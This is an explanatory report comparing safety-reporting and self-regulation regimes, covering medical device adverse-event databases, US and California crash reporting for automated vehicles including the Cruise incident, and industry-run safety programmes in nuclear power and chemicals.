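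England's national incident-reporting system had received 1.7 million reports, about a fifth of them on patient falls. Macrae thinks hospitals could count common falls in other ways and reserve incident reports for serious or unusual events. He says a hospital where staff keep reporting the same problem is good at reporting but poor at learning. He also objects to using the number of reports to measure safety, because the number may fall when staff get used to a hazard or tired of reporting it.

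Macrae argues that a report needs only enough information for someone to decide whether to investigate. If a nurse gives a patient a medicine meant for someone else, that fact alone justifies an inquiry, and asking the nurse to explain the error at length on the form may produce guesses. The investigators should also be independent of the managers whose decisions they may have to criticise. In many hospitals staff report to their own superiors, whereas an airline's safety team typically reports to the board.

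The inspector general's findings support Macrae's main point about hospitals. Of the 40 events that staff reported in the 2012 study, only five led to a change in policy. These hospitals would have gained little from hundreds more reports unless they also had people with the time and authority to act on them. Macrae's account does make aviation sound better than it sometimes is. Government radar data showed thousands of close encounters near Reagan National, and nobody acted on them.

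The United States also tried to copy the way airlines pool their data. Under a 2005 law, hospitals can send confidential reports to patient safety organisations, which combine them and advise hospitals on what to change. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concludes that the programme has fallen short in spreading lessons nationally.

### Public reports on medical devices

A medical device manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that one of its devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again, which makes some near misses reportable by law. The deadline is five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths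 to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, but they normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can report if they wish.

The FDA puts these reports in a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. MAUDE omits patients' names but, unlike aviation's public database, identifies the company and product. A hospital choosing an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein, can therefore look up the problems reported with each model.

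An adverse-event database can't be used to determine which pump is safer if it doesn't record how many of each model are in use. Suppose one model has 1,000 reports and another has 200. If hospitals use 500,000 of the first and 20,000 of the second, the first has 2 reports per 1,000 pumps and the second has 10.

The timing of reports can mislead too. Essure was a small coil, sold in the United States from 2002, that doctors placed in the fallopian tubes as permanent birth control. Zou, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, found 4,994 reports about it in the first ten months of 2018. That July, its maker, Bayer, announced that it would end US sales. Women were already suing the company, and a report filed in 2018 could describe an injury from years earlier. The count is therefore poor evidence of how common injuries were or whether they were increasing.

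Adverse-event reports are more useful when combined with other information. Doctors had linked breast implants to a rare cancer of the immune system, but it was less clear how much the risk varied between brands. By July 2019 the FDA had identified 573 cases worldwide, and 481 of those patients had implants made by Allergan. These counts weren't enough to show that Allergan's implants were riskier, because the company might have sold more implants than its competitors. But the FDA also estimated that the risk with Allergan's rough-surfaced implants was about six times that of other makers' rough-surfaced implants sold in the United States. It asked Allergan to recall them, and the company did so worldwide.

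Individual reports can also contain little information. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counts 5.1 million reports in the database from 2015 to 2019 and finds that the manufacturer had evaluated the device in only 37 per cent of cases. Manufacturers cannot examine some devices because they are still inside the patient or a hospital has thrown them away. Even so, collecting millions of reports without examining the device looks a lot like the problem Macrae describes in hospitals.

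### Late reports and hidden reports

Many reports arrive long after the deadline. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined more than 4.4 million reports that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, 13.6 per cent were late, and more than two-thirds of those were filed over six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Roughly 400,000 reports were therefore at least five months overdue.

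News coverage often gave the share of late reports as nearly a third, but that figure also includes reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. The missing dates are also a problem because the FDA can't enforce a deadline if it doesn't know when the reporting period began.

Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) reports that three manufacturers accounted for about half of the late reports, so the FDA could fix much of the problem by dealing with a few companies. This doesn't show that the three were unusually careless, because large companies with widely used products would file more late reports than others even if they were equally punctual. The products involved included some that patients depend on every day, such as insulin pumps and glucose monitors.

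For about two decades the FDA kept millions of reports out of public view. Its alternative summary reporting programme let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of a separate report on each event. This saved staff from reading thousands of nearly identical reports, but the summaries did not appear in MAUDE. In March 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. The FDA ended the programme that year and released records of about 5.7 million incidents going back to 1999.

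Surgical staplers, which close tissue inside the body, show the damage this could do. A stapler that misfires can cause severe bleeding or a leak. For 2016, Kaiser Health News found 84 stapler reports in the public database and nearly 10,000 malfunctions in the hidden summaries. A surgeon who checked the public database would have thought staplers hardly ever failed. The FDA had the larger number all along, yet it kept these staplers in its lowest-risk category. It proposed stricter rules in 2019, after the investigation, and made them final in 2021.

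Even if reports were faster and more complete, the FDA would still depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. In an editorial published with the study of late reports, researchers argue that MAUDE should supplement active surveillance, in which regulators search data from routine medical care for signs of device problems (quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 2025). Those data include patients whose devices worked properly, so they could supply the exposure figures that MAUDE lacks. They could also reveal a faulty device even if its manufacturer never filed a report.

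## Crash reporting for automated vehicles

A driverless taxi records its own speed, braking and surroundings, so its operator is much less likely to miss a crash than a hospital is to miss an infection. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and it publishes the reports with the companies' names. But NHTSA's files, like the public database of medical devices, contain no exposure data, so they show how many crashes a company reported but not how many miles its cars drove.

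### The federal order

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes. The agency sent it to 108 companies in June 2021, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. It now applies to 106. The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as General Motors' Super Cruise, can steer and control speed together, but a human driver has to pay attention throughout.

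A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without that window, a company could leave out crashes in which the software handed control to the driver just before impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
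|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user hit | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

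The five-day reporting period starts when the company hears about the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it hasn't verified the account. A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Companies can request confidentiality from NHTSA for only three items: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the company's written description of the crash (the narrative). In the narrative, the company must bracket the words it wants withheld and justify the request, which NHTSA can reject.

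After the 2024 election, Donald Trump's transition team recommended repealing the order because it required "excessive" data collection, according to a Reuters report relayed in Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. NHTSA kept the order but trimmed it from June 2025. It dropped the one-day deadline for some crashes and added the $1,000 threshold. It also stopped requiring multiple reports of the same crash from different companies, and monthly reports from companies that had no crashes. NHTSA estimates that companies now spend about 19,000 hours a year on the paperwork, down from 31,000. Consumer Reports' *transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the amendment for removing some reports without doing much about crashes that companies fail to report.

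In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the 2025 terms (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). It rejected requests to add mileage, near misses and independent checks of the reports. It also plans to write the order into permanent regulations, since the current version lasts only until 2028.

### California's disengagement reports

California used a different measure, disengagements, which are occasions when the software fails or a test driver has to take over for safety. Under testing rules that date from 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated vehicles to report their disengagements and miles driven each year. The number of miles per disengagement looks like a score for the software.

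A company can change its reported disengagement rate without changing its software. Suppose its test drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles. If the company decides that 50 of these takeovers were necessary for safety, it reports one disengagement every 2,000 miles. If it decides that only 10 were, it reports one every 10,000 miles and looks five times better. It could also improve the rate by testing on quiet suburban streets, where driving is easier, or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

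The reports also left out the vehicles that mattered most to the public. Companies had to report disengagements for vehicles on a testing permit, but not for those in service under a commercial permit.

California ended disengagement reports on April 28, 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists what companies must report instead:

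- total miles driven
- failures of the driving system that made a test driver take over
- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it
- hard braking by test vehicles on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour.

The hard-braking rule requires a company to report when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The car's own sensors can record whether this happened. The rule matters because 58 per cent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, which sudden braking can cause. A company could still program its cars to brake just below the limit to avoid reporting. That would be an improvement if the cars had been braking for no reason, but dangerous if a pedestrian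 was ahead.

Stopped robotaxis had blocked streets and emergency vehicles in San Francisco for years, but the DMV learned about them only from social media and the news. Companies must now file immobilisation reports that state how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. They must also send the DMV their crash reports in the federal format, whatever permit they hold, even if NHTSA drops its own order.

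### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then directed it to pull over, and it dragged her 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV said that the part it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. According to the California State Assembly, the company faced claims that it had paused the video before the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate blamed a poor internet connection for interrupting the video in some of its meetings with officials, but also found that Cruise's staff had relied on the video instead of describing what happened. A poor connection can't explain why Cruise's first written reports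 to NHTSA under the general order also left out the dragging.

The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and then got the full video from Cruise. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision.

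The fines came later and totaled about $2.1 million, which would hardly have worried General Motors. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports and California's utilities regulator $112,500. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine to avoid prosecution. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise couldn't run a driverless taxi service in San Francisco without them. It never got them back, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding. The closure was therefore not simply a result of the omission.

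An earlier crash gives a rough idea of what might have happened if Cruise had been honest. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign after a rounding error shut down its driving system. The DMV quickly withdrew Pony.ai's driverless permit even though the company had reported the crash. But Pony.ai corrected the code, NHTSA accepted the repair, and by late 2022 the DMV had let the company test again with a safety driver. Pony.ai's crash was much less serious than Cruise's, so Cruise's omission explains only part of the difference in how the two companies fared.

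Companies get no safe harbour for these reports, so they have a reason to leave things out. Suppose an honest report would do a company 20 units of harm through bad publicity and new restrictions, and getting caught hiding the facts would do it 100. Hiding them then makes sense only if the chance of getting caught is below one in five. Cruise was much more likely than that to be caught, because its car had recorded the dragging and several agencies were asking about the same crash and could compare what Cruise had told them. When a hospital fails to report an infection, nobody else may have an account of it.

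By August 2023, Cruise cars had been blocking emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, but the DMV's only formal power was to suspend or revoke a permit. It instead negotiated a voluntary 50 per cent cut in Cruise's fleet. The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict the number of cars and the area, hours or weather in which they operate. It can now act on a worrying report without shutting down a company's operations, so companies have less to fear from filing one.

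### Crash counts and miles

Suppose one company reports 300 crashes over 100 million miles, or 3 crashes per million miles. A second company reports 12 crashes but doesn't publish its mileage. Its rate would be 12 per million miles if its cars drove 1 million miles, but 1.2 if they drove 10 million. The second company has the lower crash rate only if its cars drove more than 4 million miles, which no one can determine from the crash count alone.

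A company's crash count can rise while its crash rate falls. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road, but its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). For example, a rise from 20 crashes in 4 million miles to 60 in 15 million would triple the count but cut the rate from 5 per million miles to 4. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 paper, found a correlation of 0.73 between a company's monthly crashes and its monthly miles in California's early test data, so mileage alone accounted for about half the variation in crashes.

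The counts also depend on how much a company knows about its own cars. By late 2024 Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes, including 40 of the 45 fatal ones in NHTSA's files. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted by Reuters, pointed out that Tesla had more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collected more crash data from them in real time. If two carmakers each had 100 reportable crashes, and one learned of 90 through live data while the other learned of 30 through complaints, the first would look three times as dangerous. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) asked the agency to ensure that companies can't avoid reporting crashes because of how they access vehicle data. NHTSA replied that companies already have to report crashes they learn about from any source, but that requirement doesn't cover crashes they never learn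 about.

NHTSA says it does not collect mileage because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and because it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for an agency looking for a fault in one system, but crash reports without mileage are much less useful to a passenger choosing between robotaxis or a city deciding whether to welcome them. Operators of driverless fleets already know their mileage and could easily publish it. Carmakers would find it harder to report mileage for driver assistance, because they would need to know how far each customer drove with the system on.

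### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Researchers can therefore calculate Waymo's crash rate by dividing the number of its crashes in NHTSA's files by its mileage.

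Waymo's own researchers have done most of this work. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their peer-reviewed studies. The first, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues in 2024, covered 7.1 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80 per cent lower than the human benchmark, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55 per cent lower. A 2025 study by Kusano's team in *Traffic Injury Prevention* extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Overall, it had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, though there were few of these to compare.

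The benchmark is an estimate of how often human drivers would crash on similar roads in the same cities. People often don't report minor collisions, while Waymo has to report nearly all of its own, so comparing the raw numbers would make human drivers look too safe. The 2024 study corrected for this, as well as for road and vehicle type, but the size of such a correction is partly a matter of judgement. The injury results are more reliable than the results for all crashes because people are more likely to report a crash if someone is hurt.

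Insurance claims are a partly independent check. Researchers from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with drivers of newer cars with modern safety features. The claims don't depend on what Waymo reports to NHTSA, but Waymo employees helped write this study too.

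Together the studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. They provide little evidence about deaths, because US roads have only a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so even 200 million miles are too few for a useful comparison. The findings also can't be applied to other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* makes up for the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report, but that method can't show which company crashes least.

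### Withheld narratives

In the files NHTSA released during 2025, Tesla withheld its crash narratives as confidential, while Waymo's were mostly readable. Readers could often tell from Waymo's narratives whether its car had turned across someone's path or had been waiting at a red light when another driver hit it. They had to guess what happened in Tesla's crashes from the remaining entries, such as the damage and what the car was doing beforehand.

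NHTSA sees the full narrative, so withholding it from the public needn't delay an investigation. But outside researchers can't study it, and other companies learn little about a fault that their own software might share. Aviation's public database removes the airline's name but keeps the pilot's narrative so that other airlines can learn from it, whereas NHTSA publishes the company's name and lets the company withhold the narrative. Without mileage, the name is of limited use for comparing companies.

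### What regulators acted on

The reports have been more useful to NHTSA than to the public. By late 2024 the agency had used them to investigate crashes involving six companies, including Tesla and Cruise, according to Engadget. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) credits the data with helping NHTSA encourage several voluntary recalls. Recalls of automated vehicles are often software updates, which can correct the same fault in every car in the fleet.

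It is harder to say what would have happened without the general order, because NHTSA also uses complaints, police reports and the news. It investigated Cruise's hard braking after complaints, and closed the case in August 2024 after Cruise recalled the software. In May 2024 it opened an investigation of Waymo after 22 reports of unexpected behaviour or possible traffic violations, 17 of them collisions. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that this investigation ended after Waymo updated its software. The other five reports involved no collision, so the order would not have required them.

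The most serious action against Waymo, a ban from California's freeways, also concerned near misses. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis that could fail to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It resumed freeway rides later in the year. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV imposed the ban on November 11, using its new power to restrict part of a company's operations. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

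Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101. If so, it did not have to report the incident under the general order, though a separate law requires companies to tell NHTSA about safety defects. The peer-reviewed studies could not have revealed the problem either, since they count only crashes and cover miles driven before Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. NHTSA had declined six months earlier to add near misses to the order because of the extra paperwork. It could limit that burden by requiring reports only of specific events, such as a driverless car entering a closed construction zone.

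## Industry-run standards in nuclear power and chemicals

American nuclear operators wrote their own safety rules after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. American chemical companies did the same after the Bhopal gas leak, which also led to the Toxics Release Inventory. The nuclear programme covers every operator and is backed by a federal regulator. The chemical programme covered only about one firm in ten and had no compulsory outside checks for some fifteen years.

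### Why one plant's accident threatened every operator

In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees describes how the Three Mile Island accident changed the way utilities saw each other. They realised that another bad accident at any plant could lead the government to close all of them, even those run by utilities with perfect records.

Insurance law also makes nuclear operators financially liable for each other's accidents. As of 2010, the Price-Anderson Act required each operator to buy $375 million of private liability cover (Hausman 2013, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*). If the claims from an accident exceeded that, every operator in the country had to contribute up to about $112 million for each of its reactors. The 104 reactors then running made up a pool of about $11.6 billion, and a company with ten reactors could owe over $1.1 billion for another company's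 accident.

Because of this shared exposure, a precaution that loses money for an operator acting alone can benefit every operator if all adopt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 operators have one plant each, and an accident costs the plant's owner 300 and each of the other 29 operators 20. A precaution that removes a one-in-twenty yearly chance of an accident saves the owner 15 a year on average and saves the other operators 29 in total. If the precaution costs 25 a year, an operator that adopts it alone loses 10. If all 30 adopt it, each pays 25 and avoids 44 (15 from its own plant and 29 from the others), so each is 19 better off.

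Each operator would still gain 10 by secretly skipping the precaution while the others take it. Because they share the exposure, operators have a strong reason to police one another but no extra reason to comply themselves.

### Inspections by peers and grades for chief executives

Nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to police themselves. INPO has 27 members, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The members helped write INPO's performance standards, committed to meeting them, and gave INPO the authority to press any member to change.

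INPO's inspection teams include staff from other utilities, who know what a well-run plant looks like. INPO grades each plant and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives in private. The head of a badly run plant therefore has to face the people whose businesses he is putting at risk. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes the system's success to the involvement of chief executives and the harsh but private reviews.

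A bad grade can also raise insurance premiums, because the industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers INPO's grades when setting them. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Jeff Place of INPO calls the insurer part of "the fabric of how the industry works" but gives the utilities most of the credit for the industry's improvement.

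The public doesn't see the grades. As with pilots' reports, secrecy makes people more willing to discuss their failures, but INPO doesn't remove the names because it relies on embarrassment among peers. People who live near a plant have to rely on the NRC's inspections, whose results are public.

Claims Journal also says that federal authority, costly penalties and public embarrassment are not what makes INPO work. That seems to overstate the role of peer pressure. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) cites Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and reports that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Two referrals in about two decades is not many, but a shutdown is so expensive that even a small chance of one would worry most managers. An executive who fixes a problem after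 a bad grade may credit his peers' disapproval when he listened to them partly because of the NRC.

### Reactors that run more and stop less

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time. By 2010 the figure had been above 90 per cent for three years, according to Claims Journal. Unplanned shutdowns fell from several a year at a typical reactor around 1980 to fewer than one by the 2000s. These shutdowns are a better measure of safety than running time, which a manager can increase by putting off repairs. An emergency shutdown usually means something has malfunctioned, and the sudden loss of power puts extra strain on the plant. Operators also can't hide a shutdown, because meters record the electricity they send to the grid.

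It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some troubled plants closed. There is also no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that nearly every firm in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders to compare with members.

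Electricity deregulation also contributed. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that selling reactors to companies in competitive markets raised the reactors' output by 10 percentage points. About half the country's reactors were sold this way, so the sales would account for roughly 5 points of the industry's 30-point rise.

### Nuclear safety under competition

When utilities sold nuclear reactors, some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. State regulators had set the utilities' electricity prices and let them recover their costs, while the new owners depended on market prices. Hausman (2014) tested this fear in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, using a difference-in-differences comparison of reactors that utilities sold and reactors that they kept. The two groups had similar safety records before the sales, and which reactors were sold depended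 largely on state electricity laws.

Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. The 2013 version of her study gives these estimates:

| Measure | Change at the reactors utilities sold, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Unplanned power changes, including emergency shutdowns | −17% |
| Fires | −46% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | −35% |
| Total radiation exposure of workers | −25% |
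| Average radiation exposure per worker | −18% |

Fires and enforcement actions are rare, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but Hausman could rule out even moderate increases in the number of unsafe events. Because the reactors also ran more after the sales, there was more time for something to go wrong, so the improvement was larger per unit of electricity generated.

The likely reason is that an idle reactor loses money, and the new owners could not pass much of that loss on to customers, as a regulated utility could. They therefore had more reason to prevent the faults that stop a reactor. Running costs were about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour at nuclear plants and 4.1 cents at fossil-fuel plants, which often set the market price. At a price of 4.1 cents, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that stops for a day loses roughly $450,000 in operating profit.

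Competition therefore doesn't always erode safety. But these owners faced little or no competitive penalty for safety, since careful maintenance of a reactor doesn't make its electricity less appealing to buyers. The study can't show what happens in a market where the safer product is slower or less attractive to customers.

Hausman (2014) cautions in an article for the London School of Economics that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophic accident, the worst danger. The law caps operators' liability for such an accident, which leaves them too little incentive to avoid one. Her explanation also depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, and an owner about to close a reactor permanently might skip repairs. Both groups of reactors stayed under NRC and INPO oversight throughout, so the results show how competition worked with a strict baseline in place.

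### Responsible Care and its missing sanctions

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. King and Lenox report that most people, except those living within a few miles of a plant, didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. A careful company could therefore do little on its own to protect its reputation.

In 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made its Responsible Care programme a condition of membership. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, process safety, transport and emergency planning, but set no limits on emissions or accidents. Members had to keep reducing waste and releases, but each company chose its own target. King and Lenox note that a company could satisfy this requirement by using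 less paper in its offices.

Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could in principle expel a company that ignored the codes, but it never had. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it restricts agreements between competitors and so limits how far a trade association can punish its members.

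Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses two ways such a programme can fail. Dirty companies may join to benefit from the reputation of clean ones (adverse selection), and members may adopt the codes without following them (moral hazard). In both cases, they free ride on the companies that keep their promises. AI companies' voluntary commitments raise the same concern.

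### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested the programme with Toxics Release Inventory data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. This partly answers Dudley's complaint that the inventory treats all pounds alike. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business.

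Companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more for their size and line of business. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but the decline sped up after 1990 only among firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners may have turned their attention to those firms, in which case membership protected companies from pressure that would have made them improve.

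The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. That test is weak, though, because it relies on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticise the production figures used to estimate plant size, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

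In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to a comparable plant outside it. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this increase would offset roughly four years of that decline.

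To separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from differences between firms that join and firms that don't, the researchers looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, pressure on Dow Chemical over a plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. If pollution from the Louisiana plant then changed, membership would be the likely cause.

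This works only if trouble in New Jersey doesn't affect the Louisiana plant in some other way. The programme would look worse than it was if Dow moved dirty production from one plant to the other, as some power companies did under greenhouse gas reporting. It would look better if Dow applied in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey.

An earlier version of the study found no reduction in pollution intensity (pollution relative to a plant's size) and found an increase in only some of its tests. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased it.

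### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two researchers got a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 per cent. They counted only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, which are hard to hide.

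In the raw data, members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year and other plants had 1.12, according to slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran titled *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The large benefit appears only when the model corrects for the kind of firm that joins. The corrected model implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-members.

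The size of the estimate is also doubtful because the researchers got a larger one for a subset of the accidents, those involving process failures or breaches of safety rules related to the codes. They estimated that membership prevented 5.75 of these per 100 plants a year. A programme can't prevent more accidents of one type than it prevents in total, unless it causes others. With only 304 accidents in the data, the model was probably too imprecise to give a reliable number.

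A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Members' actual rate was 1.59, so this is a fall of about 30 per cent from the estimated 2.25 without the programme. This estimate is more believable, though matching can't correct for differences that the data don't record.

Responsible Care may have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that having fewer accidents lowers a firm's insurance and liability costs, and that firms can often prevent accidents by getting managers to pay attention. The programme required chief executives to sign safety reports, and other executives questioned them at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually takes expensive equipment, and much of the benefit goes to the neighbours. If this is right, an industry-run programme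 works best when it pushes firms towards something already in their interest.

### Adding outside auditors

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that the association introduced a voluntary review of members' management systems in 1996. It announced a larger overhaul in 2002. By then, laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988. From 2005, members had to hire independent auditors to inspect their headquarters and plants. The first audits were due by the end of 2007, and members needed a new certificate every three years.

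Academic criticism may have helped bring this about. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, says that a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

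The accident result is the weaker of the two. If accidents were as common as in the earlier study, Li and colleagues would have had only about 130 accidents to analyze, too few to detect a modest improvement. Some members may also have improved early, after the 2002 announcement, which would hide part of the effect.

Another reason certification might not have cut emissions is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress. A company could have an excellent system of this kind even if its goals were easy to meet.

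The American Chemistry Council views Responsible Care more favourably. It says its members are three times as safe for workers as the chemical industry overall, and points out that outside auditors check them. But its members differ from other chemical companies in size and products, so this comparison can't show how much the programme contributed. Members' plants had more serious accidents than others in the 1990s, so they may have improved a lot since, or the association's measure may mostly reflect minor injuries.

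### When an industry can police itself

INPO has few members, and each has a lot to lose from an accident at any other. King and Lenox's data included about 160 Responsible Care members in 1996, in an industry of about 1,500 firms. With that many firms, most get only a small share of the benefit from improving the industry's reputation. Very large companies such as DuPont are an exception, because they have so much at stake that they may gain from acting even if others free ride.

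Nuclear operators could protect themselves only by preventing serious accidents, because such accidents are almost impossible to conceal. A chemical company's routine pollution, by contrast, hurts other chemical companies only if the public notices and blames the industry. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can therefore help its members by improving their image without reducing their pollution.

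It also helped that the utilities mostly weren't competing when they founded INPO. A utility with a local monopoly could teach another how to run a reactor without losing a customer. Chemical companies had trade secrets to protect, and rivals who would gain from any cost they took on alone.

INPO's inspectors look at how a plant runs, and their grades have consequences for the people in charge. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" who can judge each firm's performance and impose a penalty. Responsible Care had neither such outsiders nor a credible penalty before 2005, and certification added only the outsiders. The studies of certification therefore show that this kind of inspection did little on its own, not that all inspection is useless.

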